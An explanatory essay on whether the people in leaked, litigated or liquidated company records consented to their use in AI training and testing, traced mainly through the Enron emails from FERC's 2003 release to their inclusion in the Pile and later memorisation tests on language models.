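# Consent and the use of leaked, litigated and liquidated company records to train and test AI

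## How private records become AI data, and whose consent is in question

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, learn from large collections of text. Developers take most of that text from websites, books and computer code, which people wrote for an audience. A smaller part began as private writing, such as office email, staff chat and internal memos. Such records leave a company when a regulator publishes them, a lawsuit or statute forces their disclosure, someone steals them, or the company goes bankrupt and sells them. Developers want them because real workplace correspondence is hard to find. The research group EleutherAI built the Pile, a corpus (a collection of texts for study or for training and testing models), from 22 sources. One of them is a company's email, and Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, noted that the other sources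 typically contain nothing like it. The people who wrote such records, or are described in them, have rarely had a say in how they are used.

### One email and the people in it

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an energy company sends a colleague a routine email confirming a delivery figure for a customer. She apologises for the delay and explains that a third member of the team is in hospital for an operation. Two years later the company collapses, and a government agency demands its email and posts the messages online. University researchers download the files, delete duplicates and sort the rest by mailbox. Another group adds the cleaned version to a training corpus, and an AI company trains a model on that corpus. The emails of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, became AI data in much the same way.

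The analyst is the author, so her permission would be authorial consent. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the dataset of that name, treats ambiguous or unknown authorial consent as no consent. The analyst's permission would cover only her own words. Her colleague is the recipient, and becomes an author too by replying. The man in hospital is a third party, someone a record describes who neither wrote nor held it. He probably has the most to lose from the record's release and the least chance of knowing it exists.

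The custodians are the organisations that hold the records. The employer is the first, because it ran the mail server. In the United States it usually also owns the copyright in what staff write as part of their jobs, so it could license the analyst's sentences to a developer. It is much less clear that it could give permission for the man in hospital, because his interest is in his privacy, which doesn't depend on who owns the copyright. The agency becomes a custodian when it takes its copy. The dataset's maker becomes one later, and decides which messages stay in and who may download them.

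Custodians can also leave the question of consent to users. The Library of Congress warns in its entry for the *Enron Email Dataset* that users may need permission from holders of privacy rights. To seek that permission, a user would have to start from twenty-year-old email addresses at a company that no longer exists.

### How records get out

The investigation in the example is one route among several, and each authorises something different.

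| Route | Who decides | What the decision authorises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory release | An agency that obtained the records in an investigation | The public may read what the agency publishes | Enron's emails |
| Litigation | The parties and the court | In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records, the opponent may use them for the case; the public may read them only if a filing, order or settlement opens them | Tobacco companies' internal documents |
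| Breach | An intruder or leaker | Nothing | RockYou users' passwords |
| Disclosure statute | A legislature | An agency must publish what the statute covers, apart from any exemptions | The Epstein files |
| Bankruptcy sale | The failed company and the court | The buyer takes over the company's rights in the records, on the terms the court approves | Spirit Airlines staff messages |

The people in the email do not decide in any of these rows. Those who do decide mostly settle who may read the records. In the sale, buyer and seller can also bargain over later uses, but the other routes leave open what a reader may build with the records.

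In practice, researchers tend to treat availability as sufficient reason to use data. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers make and use datasets, quotes one data scientist's rule: "if it is available to us, we ingest it". *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) applies a more careful form of the same reasoning, calling the Enron emails an appropriate basis for a test collection because they are free to obtain and carry no restrictive licence. That addresses licensing, but not the consent of people whose information is in the emails, such as the man in hospital.

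In *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) argue that public availability should be the starting point for ethical reasoning. They point out that researchers even use passwords that hackers leaked, and so benefit from a crime.

### Training, fine-tuning and testing

In training, a program feeds a model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. The program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The analyst's email helps to set the parameters but is not stored in the model as a file. Sometimes the model memorises a passage and can later reproduce it.

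Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material. A developer might use several thousand office emails and their replies to make a general model better at drafting business correspondence.

Training an agent, a model that takes actions such as searching files or sending messages, works differently. Developers build a simulated workplace, called a training environment, with an inbox, a calendar and shared folders. They then set the agent a task, such as finding out why a delivery was late and writing to the customer. A program scores the result, and the developers' software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Real company records make the simulation convincing. If they included the analyst's email, an agent could read it, and perhaps answer in her name, over thousands of attempts.

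Testing a model on the email does not change the model's parameters, so the email leaves no trace in the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or documents for measuring and comparing models. Paullada and colleagues define a task as a set of inputs, a set of outputs and an expected mapping between them. The input might be the email, and the expected output a label marking it as containing health information. A tester runs the model and counts the right answers.

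Testing still exposes the people in the records. Crowdworkers read the messages to write the labels for *SARA* (2024), another test collection built on Enron's email. If a benchmark's makers post it online, the records in it can also end up in the training data of later models.

Someone who accepts one of these uses might still refuse another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*, a person consents to another's act "under a certain description" of it. A patient who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to any other touching. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who records for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could later produce political endorsements in the actor's voice, which the original permission did not cover.

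Some laws follow the same logic. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that a company relying on consent under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) needs consent for each purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets India's data protection act as requiring fresh consent for any new purpose, including model training, unless one of the act's listed uses applies.

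Permission can be open-ended. Since 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, US federal regulations have allowed people who donate blood in a medical trial to authorise its use in any future trial without being asked again. But researchers do ask these donors once, and the donors know that the blood is for research, whereas the analyst was telling a colleague about a delivery.

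### What informed consent requires

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects wrote *The Belmont Report* (1979), the classic American statement on consent, for medical and behavioural research. The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The information it lists includes the purpose of the research and the chance to withdraw at any time. Listed separately, the conditions for consent are notice, understanding, voluntariness, a defined purpose and the ability to withdraw.

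Most reuse of old records fails to give the writers notice, even when the writing was public from the start. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.2% of Twitter users did not know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not do so without permission. An office worker writing to one colleague had even less reason than these users, who posted publicly, to expect researchers to read the message.

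Understanding is harder to define. Pistilli and Trevelin think that generative AI, which produces new text, images or speech, rules it out because nobody can foresee all the outputs that their data might make possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether consent requires real comprehension or only a fair opportunity to understand. If a fair opportunity is enough, a developer could obtain valid consent for old emails today by finding the writers and explaining the plan properly, though this might not suffice if real comprehension is required.

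Whether consent is voluntary is a particular problem in workplaces. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects warned of unjustifiable pressure when people in authority urge a course of action, especially where sanctions are possible. An employer asking staff to approve the reuse of their messages is in that position, and a clause in an employment contract is weak evidence that they chose freely.

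If someone withdraws consent, a dataset's maker can delete their emails from the next version, but not from copies that others have already downloaded. Withdrawing from a trained model is harder, because removing one person's influence is very difficult without retraining the whole model, and some of it may remain even then, according to Pistilli and Trevelin. Some people resent being unable to withdraw. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes a "reluctant data contributor", who would pull their data out of AI training if they had the information and the opportunity.

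*SARA* defends its use of the Enron emails partly by arguing that former employees had ten years to request removal. The argument has some force for people who knew about the release and did not object. But silence expresses consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, as critics of presumed consent argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account. Someone who has never heard of a corpus has not chosen to stay silent about it. The man in hospital might not find the email about him even if he searched the mailboxes for his own address, since he neither sent nor received it.

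### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, doubts that better consent forms would solve such problems. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she traced the flaw to the assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Her alternative is contextual integrity, a theory she first developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why people can have privacy claims even in public places. The theory defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy. For example, a patient's diagnosis should reach the nurse but not an advertiser.

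Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters, and insists that an analyst fill in all of them before judging it. For the email they come out like this:

| Parameter | In the office | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The analyst | The agency, then the dataset's maker |
| Recipient | One colleague | Anyone online, AI developers included |
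| Subject | The analyst, the customer, the man in hospital | The same people |
| Type of information | A delivery figure, a colleague's health | The same |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which information passes) | In confidence among colleagues, on a system the employer can inspect | Compulsion by law as far as the agency, free copying after that |

The email's wording is the same, but three of the five parameters have changed. Nissenbaum uses this comparison to argue against the "public is public" defence of putting court records online. A paper file in a courthouse and a searchable copy on the web are different information flows, even if their text is identical.

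In the theory, consent is one transmission principle among many, alongside "required by law", "in confidence", "buy" and "sell". A flow of information can therefore be proper without consent. For example, citizens must report their earnings to the tax authority whether or not they consent.

Nissenbaum treats a breach of existing norms as only an initial reason to object to a new flow of information. She then asks whose interests the flow serves or harms, what ethical and political values are at stake, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. In medicine, her own example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Office workers who expect their messages to be published will presumably put less in writing. But the public has an interest in learning how a company misled its customers, which might well justify releasing the delivery figure. That interest does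 little to justify releasing news of the operation, and it has no obvious bearing on whether an unrelated firm may train a product on either.

One weakness of the theory is that it starts with a presumption in favour of established norms. Nissenbaum grants that critics may reply that practices become established because powerful people favour them. Office email is a fair example, since the employer writes the rules. Another weakness is that the five parameters describe who receives information and on what condition, but not what the recipient does with it. They would be the same for a laboratory that downloads the email to test a model and one that downloads it to train a model. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, for use. She is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by taking over the firm that holds it, even where rules would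 restrict or forbid a transfer between the two. The sale of a bankrupt company's records presents much the same problem.

### Questions for the maker of a dataset

A more practical tool comes from Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal that first circulated in 2018. They observed that electronic components come with a datasheet listing operating characteristics and recommended uses, and proposed the same for datasets. Several of their questions bear directly on released records:

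- Does the dataset contain confidential data, including "the content of individuals' non-public communications"?
- Did the makers collect the data from the individuals directly, or through third parties?
- Did anyone notify those individuals, and in what words?
- Did the individuals consent to the collection and use of their data, and to what exact language?
- If they consented, can they revoke that consent later, or for certain uses?
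- Has anyone analysed the dataset's potential impact on them?

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes/no answers, and hoped that dataset creators would read them before collecting anything, while they could still change their plans. Someone who assembles a corpus from a regulator's website reads them long after the data was collected. Pennekamp and colleagues add that datasheets assume an identifiable creator who can state where the data came from. They also point to guidelines from the Association of Internet Researchers, which suit reused data better because they ask whether any initial consent covers the intended reuse and whether the people concerned could conceivably object.

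Biderman and colleagues answered a version of these questions for the Pile. They answered "No" on whether people had been notified, whether there was a way to revoke consent, and whether an impact analysis had been done. They wrote that the extent of consent varied by dataset. They said they were not aware of any confidential data, though it was always possible, and that everything in the corpus was already publicly available. The Pile includes the Enron emails, which were not public when they were sent.

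## The Enron emails: a regulator's release and two decades of redaction

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that regulates interstate sales of electricity and natural gas, made the Enron emails public on 26 March 2003. It posted about 1.6 million messages and documents, most of them from 2000 to 2002, in a searchable online database.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) obtained the Enron emails while investigating the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when power prices soared, utilities went bankrupt and the state had rolling blackouts. In February 2002 the agency ordered its staff to find out whether anyone had manipulated prices in the western markets, and in May a contractor copied the emails at Enron's headquarters in Houston. The legal analyst Andrew Napolitano said on Fox News in October 2003 that Enron had given up its hard drives without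 a subpoena.

### Who had a chance to object

In a notice dated 5 March 2003, FERC announced that it intended to release everything companies had submitted in the investigation. It allowed seven days for comments and invited them from any "submitter of information with a confidentiality interest". Enron had submitted the emails, so the invitation did not cover the people who wrote them. They were also unlikely to see the notice in time, because the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, printed it on 12 March, the day comments were due.

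Eighteen companies and organisations replied, but Enron did not. FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003), dated 21 March, answered their objections and set out the agency's legal authority. The Federal Power Act lets FERC publish what it learns in whatever form best serves the public. FERC's regulations require only five days' notice before it releases material that a company has marked confidential. The Freedom of Information Act exempts some private and commercial information from compulsory disclosure, but FERC concluded that the exemptions allowed it to withhold such information without requiring it to do so.

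Three companies had objected to the release of personal information about their employees, including private conversations on recorded trading calls. FERC replied that such conversations were "unfortunate, but not sufficient to override the public's need" for the full record, and that redacting them would take too long. It also defended releasing performance appraisals, because some employees had described trading strategies in them.

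A footnote made one exception. Companies could submit redacted copies of records containing information, such as Social Security numbers, that was irrelevant to the investigation and could seriously harm someone. The order came out on a Friday, and the redacted copies were due the following Monday, 24 March. Enron did not meet the deadline, and only one other company did.

FERC agreed to withhold some documents at the request of the US Attorney for the Southern District of Texas, who had identified them and explained how their release could damage pending criminal trials. An Enron employee would have needed to know what was in the files to make an equally specific request.

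### The case for publication

FERC was about to decide cases that affected what millions of people had paid for power, and nobody outside the proceedings could see the evidence. It released the records on the same day as its staff's final report so that readers could check the findings against them. Two public power bodies, the Northern California Power Agency and a utility district in Snohomish County, Washington, supported full release without conditions.

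The emails were also important evidence. *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron* (Hemminger, 2005) reconstructed how investigators used them. Some messages showed that staff knew about Enron's trading practices. Others documented sales of reserve services that Enron could not provide and schemes to collect payments for relieving congestion on power lines.

FERC's own conduct was at issue, which is a good argument against letting the agency choose which emails to publish. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, used Enron emails to describe how the company had told FERC officials that scarce supply explained the price rises. If FERC had selected the emails, it could have left those out, and readers could not have known.

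The release also benefited research, though FERC did not give this as a reason. Hemminger describes the records as the first large collection of real workplace data widely available for public research. Without them, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), only people with access to large corporate or government servers could have studied business email. Hundreds of studies on subjects from machine learning to gender at work have used the collection, and it has influenced much of the software companies use to detect fraud. William Cohen, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared it to yeast, which biologists study because they already understand it so well.

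These arguments justify publishing the traders' emails and probably much of the surrounding office chatter, since an outsider can't know in advance which messages matter, but they don't justify publishing employees' Social Security numbers. FERC said it didn't separate the two because of the size of the record, which it put at over two terabytes. Most of that was probably not email. FERC's *Enron's Energy Trading Business Process and Databases* puts the storage for Enron's trading systems alone at about two terabytes, while EnronData's *FERC Enron Email Dataset* puts the email collection at over 100 gigabytes.

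Reading all the email would still have been a huge job. Swartz reports in *The electronic records conundrum* that FERC later spent 350 hours reviewing about 17,185 documents, or a little over a minute each. At that pace, sixteen people would have needed a year to read 1.6 million emails. A computer search for numbers formatted like Social Security numbers would have been much quicker and caught many of the most dangerous items.

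In *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission web site hosts pornographic Enron emails*, Senator Maria Cantwell's office accused FERC of posting lewd messages without reviewing them, while denying utilities access to documents that might show how Enron had overcharged their customers.

### Removal on request

Two days after the release, Enron filed the first of seven motions to remove material. Its employees called FERC's enforcement hotline and, Swartz reports, inundated the company with angry messages. FERC quickly took down a few of the most sensitive items, including a payroll document listing every employee's Social Security number.

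The release also exposed people who had never worked at Enron. Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) mentions an outsider who had written to an Enron employee about a youthful crush. Vincent Kaminski, an Enron research director who had repeatedly warned about the company's practices, told MIT Technology Review that the release of his messages about personnel complaints and job candidates disturbed him most. One candidate he had interviewed was upset to learn what was online.

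On 4 April Enron asked a federal appeals court to have all its emails taken down for ten days so that it could remove certain information. On 7 April the court ordered FERC to take them down, and FERC did so the same day. By then they had been online for twelve days.

On 7 April 2003, FERC invited requests for permanent removal of documents, due by 17 April. Requests had to be "detailed and specific", with enough information for staff to find each document. FERC also set up an email address for current and former employees, and for anyone else whose personal information was in Enron's files. This was its first formal offer to the people in the emails. But anyone who had not already noted which messages concerned them could no longer look them up on FERC's site. Enron knew its own files and had about 100 employees who volunteered to comb through them, advantages that someone like the man in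 hospital lacked.

Companies and individuals asked FERC to remove 141,379 documents, about 8% of the emails. FERC put the rest back online and reviewed the disputed ones over the following year. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) completed the review and gave the results of all three rounds:

| Order | Permanently withheld | Cleared for re-release |
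|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | 5,128 | 12,057 |
| December 2003 | 15,806 | 52,828 |
| March 2004 | 8,151 | 30,727 |
| Total | 29,085 | 95,612 |

The totals add up to 124,697 because some requests named the same document. The 8% is the share people asked FERC to remove, though press accounts sometimes give it as the share FERC removed. FERC permanently withheld about 23% of the documents it reviewed, which is less than 2% of the whole release. Some requests were clearly too broad, since they covered news clippings, blank messages and meeting notices.

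FERC's reviewers also made mistakes. Enron challenged 255 documents in the first batch, and FERC conceded in its *Order on Rehearing and on Motion on Disclosure of Information* (2003) that staff had cleared some containing personal information. In the same proceeding, two pipeline businesses in which Enron was a partner argued that nobody had notified them of the original release. FERC found this plausible enough to withhold 1,061 documents temporarily and give the businesses a new chance to comment. Most of the people in the emails could also have argued that nobody had notified them.

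### The versions and their numbers

FERC's database was hard for researchers to use. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and the research institute SRI International were working on CALO, a US military-funded project to build a digital office assistant. Melinda Gervasio and others at SRI repaired damaged files, and Cohen distributed the result from Carnegie Mellon. "After that, we just gave it away for free," Kaelbling recalled in Quartz's *The emails that brought down Enron still shape our daily lives*.

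Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, presented the emails as a test for programs that sort messages into folders. They removed computer-generated folders, many of which were full of duplicates, because these would have distorted a test of how people organise their mail. They had not removed private information from this "cleaned" corpus.

The Electronic Discovery Reference Model (EDRM), a standards group for companies that search electronic records in lawsuits, released a fuller version. EDRM and the software company ZL Technologies announced its second version in 2010, in formats that ordinary email programs can open. The latest version, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST* (Intellekt, 2026), is a modified copy of EDRM's second version, released as Microsoft Outlook mailbox files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

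The different message counts mostly describe different versions:

| Version | Messages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's release, 2003 | About 1.5 or 1.6 million | Email of 176 people, with attachments |
| Klimt and Yang's raw files, 2004 | 619,446 | 158 mailboxes, with many duplicates |
| Klimt and Yang's cleaned corpus, 2004 | 200,399 | 158 mailboxes, without computer-generated folders |
| Carnegie Mellon's distributed version | 517,431 | About 150 mailboxes, no attachments, some messages deleted at employees' request |
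| EDRM's second version, in Intellekt's copy | 1,227,193 | Mailboxes with 492,979 attachments |
| Intellekt's release, 2026 | 1,226,178 | 171 mailbox files with 453,832 attachments |

The figure of 1.5 million comes from the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set*, and press reports from 2003 give 1.6 million. Carnegie Mellon's version has about 100,000 fewer messages than Klimt and Yang's raw files, for reasons that are less clear. Repairs and deletions may explain some of the difference. Some descriptions say EDRM's second version has more than 1.7 million messages, but they probably count attachments too, since the messages and attachments in Intellekt's source copy total 1.72 million.

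Sources also disagree about the date of the release. Some put it in May 2002, but FERC's own orders date it to 26 March 2003. The May 2002 date may come from the copying of the email in Houston that month, or from a hearing on 15 May about other documents from FERC's investigation that were already public. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy Market Manipulation* (2002) records that hearing.

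Some accounts name Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst as the buyer and give the same price of $10,000. The evidence for Kaelbling is better because it includes her own recollection and Cohen's description of the dataset. McCallum may have bought a separate copy.

Kaelbling said the data was in the public domain and that she had paid only to have it put on a disk. But a federal agency does not end the copyright in a company's email just by publishing it. In EDRM's version, a label on every email states that ZL Technologies produced the dataset, that a Creative Commons licence covers it, and that users should credit ZL. ZL could license its own work in converting the files, but it could not give permission on behalf of the people who wrote the messages.

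### What later searches found

Carnegie Mellon's version left out attachments, including many of the spreadsheets in which companies keep personal details. EDRM's versions included the attachments, and in 2012 its data also became a free public dataset on Amazon's cloud service.

In spring 2013 the company BeyondRecognition found more than 7,500 instances of Social Security numbers, credit card numbers, birth dates, home addresses and phone numbers in the EDRM data. They belonged mostly to Enron employees, but also to spouses, children and contractors. The company alerted EDRM, FERC, Amazon and two enforcement agencies. The privacy blogger Dissent (2013) reported in *Lessons from EDRM/FERC/Enron Data Privacy Breaches (updated)* that the data was still online days later. Dissent also struggled to get an answer from Amazon, but after the story was published, Amazon replied that it was investigating.

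*SARA* notes that former employees had ten years to request removal, but this point does not apply to children whose Social Security numbers were in a parent's work files.

On 15 May 2013 EDRM and Nuix, a company that makes software for searching large collections of documents, republished EDRM's first version without more than 10,000 items that Nuix had removed. Dissent (2013), in *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set*, reproduced their announcement, which gives these counts:

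- 60 items contained credit card numbers, including contact lists with hundreds of cards each
- 572 contained Social Security or other national identity numbers, covering thousands of people
- 292 contained dates of birth
- 532 contained highly personal information, such as medical or legal matters

The four counts add up to only 1,456, so the announcement leaves most of the removed items unexplained. EDRM's founders asked anyone who found more private data to tell them.

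EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* lists only this cleansed first version as available. EDRM withdrew the original first version and the second version because they contained personal information. Intellekt built its 2026 release from a copy of the second version, but could not determine which republication the copy came from. Intellekt found government identity numbers in 95 messages and 698 attachments, so either the copy dates from before any cleansing or the cleansing missed these numbers.

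Intellekt removed 1,015 messages and 39,147 attachments. It removed most of the attachments because software could not extract text from them, and only 4,497 because it found private information in them. Intellekt warns that sensitive material may remain. Its policy kept routine mentions of health unless they revealed a serious or stigmatised condition, so the email about the man in hospital might well have stayed in.

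The release includes a suggestion to use the mailboxes in benchmarks for AI agents, and instructions that let coding agents search them. Anyone who wants a message reviewed must open a discussion on the dataset's page and give the file name and the message's ID number. That discussion is public, so a request for privacy also shows other readers where to find the message.

### Copies that nobody can recall

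Napolitano said of the emails in 2003, "You can't pull it back," and other organisations went on distributing them even after FERC's own online collection became unavailable. MuckRock's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing* reports that the collection had been unavailable since at least August 2013. The contractor hosting it said that FERC was reviewing the data, but didn't know why. North-Best (2019), in *Enron datasets*, made a records request to find out, and FERC first responded with a link to the page whose links no longer worked. FERC had published the emails so that the public could check its decisions, but its own site no longer served that purpose.

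Some of those copies had little to do with accountability or research. InternetNews' *EnronEmail.com Serves Up Juicy Messages* describes a site that offered about 514,000 emails shortly before the trial of two former Enron chief executives. The site ran contests for the most outrageous messages, including a category called "I'd fire him (or her)". The linguist Will Styler produced a more careful copy that omits the identities of senders and recipients, and he asks users to respect the privacy of people who had no part in Enron's wrongdoing.

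Each holder decides whether to honour a deletion request. The Library of Congress downloaded the Carnegie Mellon version in January 2019, so later deletions by Carnegie Mellon would not carry over to the library's copy. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers, also lists the Carnegie Mellon version. Its users download files from one another's computers, so even if the service removed the listing, people who already had the emails could keep sharing them.

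## The Enron emails inside language models

EleutherAI assembled the Pile between June and September 2020 and released it on 1 January 2021. The Enron emails are the smallest of its 22 components, taking up 0.88 of its 825 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). They came from the version that the CALO project had prepared and comprise 517,401 documents, almost the same number as in the copy distributed by Carnegie Mellon.

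A program removed each message's header, including the sender and recipient lines, but left the names and addresses in signatures and in older messages quoted in replies. EleutherAI lacked the computer memory to remove duplicates across the whole corpus, so it did this only for two components made from web pages. It also gave small components extra weight, so one pass through the Pile trains a model on the Enron emails twice. The emails make up 0.14% of the weighted data. These choices affect privacy because models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data.

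Biderman and colleagues' datasheet for the Pile lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao as models trained on it. EleutherAI's Pythia models, built in several sizes for research, were also trained on the Pile. Developers could leave the emails out, since EleutherAI published code for building custom versions of the dataset. The datasheet lists Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, under several other components but not under Enron. When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can only guess whether it includes the emails.

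### What the models gained

EleutherAI trained three models of identical design, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on different corpora cut to about 40 gigabytes. The corpora were the Pile, raw text from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and CC-100 (a filtered version of the same archive). EleutherAI then tested how well each model predicted Enron emails held out of the training data.

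The scores are in bits per byte. In plain English text, a byte is one character. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the lower the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, the more bits that piece adds to the total. The score is that total divided by the length of the text in bytes, so lower is better. *The Pile* computes it as (T/B) × ℓ / ln 2, where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), B is the number of bytes, and ℓ is the model's average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. A score of 1 means the model typically gave the correct next character a probability of one half.

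| Training data | Bits per byte on held-out Enron email | Typical probability of the correct next character |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.83 | 56% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.05 | 48% |
| CC-100 | 1.33 | 40% |

This is a large gain. The biggest version of GPT-3, which was not trained on the Pile, scored 1.02 on a sample of the same emails, even though it probably had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

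The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the emails, because EleutherAI did not train a model on the Pile without them. Chat logs and forum threads elsewhere in the corpus may have helped too. Some of the gain may also come from memorization. EleutherAI removed exact copies of the held-out messages from the training data, but that would not have removed replies that quote them.

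### Three tiers of permission

*The Pile* has a table that rates every component on three tiers of permission. The Enron emails meet two of them:

| Tier | What it requires | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can easily get the data online for free | Yes |
| Terms of service | EleutherAI obtained and used the data in line with the host's terms | Yes |
| Author | The writers agreed, or should have expected uses such as research | No |

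The terms of service are set by whoever offers the download, and the employees never agreed to them. EleutherAI itself warned that complying with a host's terms can be misleading. It noted that its use of Books3, a collection of mostly copyrighted books, complied with the host's terms even though the host had no permission to post the books. The Enron emails come from a more legitimate source, since a federal agency published them, but their host could not consent for the people who wrote them either.

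EleutherAI acknowledged that the people in the emails were "not given the ability to consent to its inclusion in any way". It also wrote that these people know how the government obtained the emails. That is probably true of most former Enron staff, but much less likely to be true of a job candidate, a customer or an employee's child.

The datasheet that followed in 2022 did not fill the gap. Biderman and colleagues answered "No" to the questions about notice, revocation and impact analysis, and reported no formal ethics review because EleutherAI had no review board. They expected the Pile to contain sensitive data but did not know how much. Asked whether individuals could be identified, they answered "Not applicable", which is plainly wrong for a corpus that contains office email with signatures.

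Both documents also get the emails' provenance wrong. *The Pile* attributes their collection to a criminal investigation, and the datasheet credits the Department of Justice in one answer while naming FERC as the funder in another. The emails became public through FERC's regulatory inquiry into power prices, not through the criminal cases against Enron executives. FERC published nearly everything it held, after giving companies a week's notice. The error matters for consent because someone who reads that the emails were evidence of a crime may assume that a prosecutor selected them, or that their writers were suspects. The datasheet also dates the latest email to February 2004, almost a year after FERC released the collection, so at least some of the dates must be wrong.

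EleutherAI could have left the emails out on ethical grounds, as it did with other material. Worried about what a model might learn from the text, it excluded the US Congressional Record because of its racist speeches and a site of erotic fiction partly because of its stereotypes. The Enron staff had written to one another in private, unlike the politicians, who made their speeches for the public record. For most other concerns, EleutherAI's policy was to document a problem rather than remove the data, which helps developers decide what to use but doesn't help someone who wants their email removed.

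### Whether reuse adds harm

EleutherAI included five components in the Pile without the authors' consent and without complying with the host's terms. It argued that using them "does not constitute significantly increased harm" beyond what their wide publication had already done. As further reasons, it said that it had processed the text and that particular files are hard to find in the Pile. The Enron emails were not among the five, so EleutherAI never made this argument for them. But the datasheet comes close when it states that the Pile contains no confidential data that was previously inaccessible.

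There is a fair case for extending the argument to Enron. By 2020 the emails had been in circulation for 17 years, and anyone curious about a former employee could search a copy made for searching, which is far easier than downloading the Pile. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) makes a similar point about models. Prompting a model with the text that comes before an email address may produce the address, but someone who has that text from a public corpus can read the address there.

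The argument fits the emails less well in other ways. One of the five components was a set of YouTube subtitles, which had an audience from the start. Copying a subtitle again may infringe someone's rights, but it doesn't reveal a secret. A private message can do new damage each time it reaches new readers, even if thousands of strangers have already seen it. The difficulty of finding a particular file also doesn't protect people named in the text, because a simple search for a name will find the file that contains it.

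The Pile also adds to the copies of the emails that nobody can withdraw. EleutherAI said it did not plan to update the corpus, and volunteers run several mirrors of it. A message that Carnegie Mellon deleted in 2021 would therefore remain in the Pile and in models already trained on it.

A more general problem is that everyone who reuses the data can make the same argument, that one more copy adds little to the total harm from all earlier copies. By that reasoning, nobody after FERC would need to ask permission, however many uses followed. The argument is also about harm, so it can show at most that permission may be unnecessary, not that anyone gave it.

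A model can add to the exposure by revealing personal details to people who never had the emails, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### Recalling an address or guessing it

An extraction test prompts a model to see whether it reproduces specific training text. Researchers used Enron's emails in such tests before large language models existed. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) tested whether its findings on artificial secrets planted in training data also held for real ones. The researchers trained a separate small model on the mail of each Enron user who had sent a secret such as a credit card number, and found that three of the secrets had been memorised. Each model was trained on only a few megabytes of one person's mail, so the result is weak evidence about models for which all the Enron emails are a tiny fraction of the training data.

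Huang and colleagues tested three GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the emails. They left out Enron's own addresses, because nearly all of these consist of a first name, a dot, a last name and the company's domain, so that a model could work them out without remembering anything. The results for the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, depended heavily on the prompt:

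| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the real email | 285 | 8.80% | None |
| The person's name, laid out like a forwarded message | 40 | 1.24% | 0.19% for addresses outside the training data |
| The name, plus five other people's addresses at the same domain | 1,200 | 37.06% | 46.85% for a simple rule |

The last row is the weakest evidence of memorization, although it looks the most alarming. The comparison rule takes the most common way of turning a name into an address in the five examples and applies it to the new name. It has no training data, yet it beat the model. Only 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers departed from the standard patterns.

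The row above it is better evidence because it includes a control, a set of addresses that were not in the model's training data. If the model were only guessing, it should have done equally well on both sets. It did about six times better on the addresses that were in its training data, though it still failed on almost 99% of them. Of the 285 addresses in the first row, 42 did not follow a standard pattern, so they are the most likely cases of real recall. The other 243 could be recall or guesswork, since a model can also memorise an address that is easy to guess.

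Huang and colleagues concluded that the models memorise personal details but are poor at connecting them with their owners. That makes it hard to look up a particular person's details, but a model could still produce someone's address by accident.

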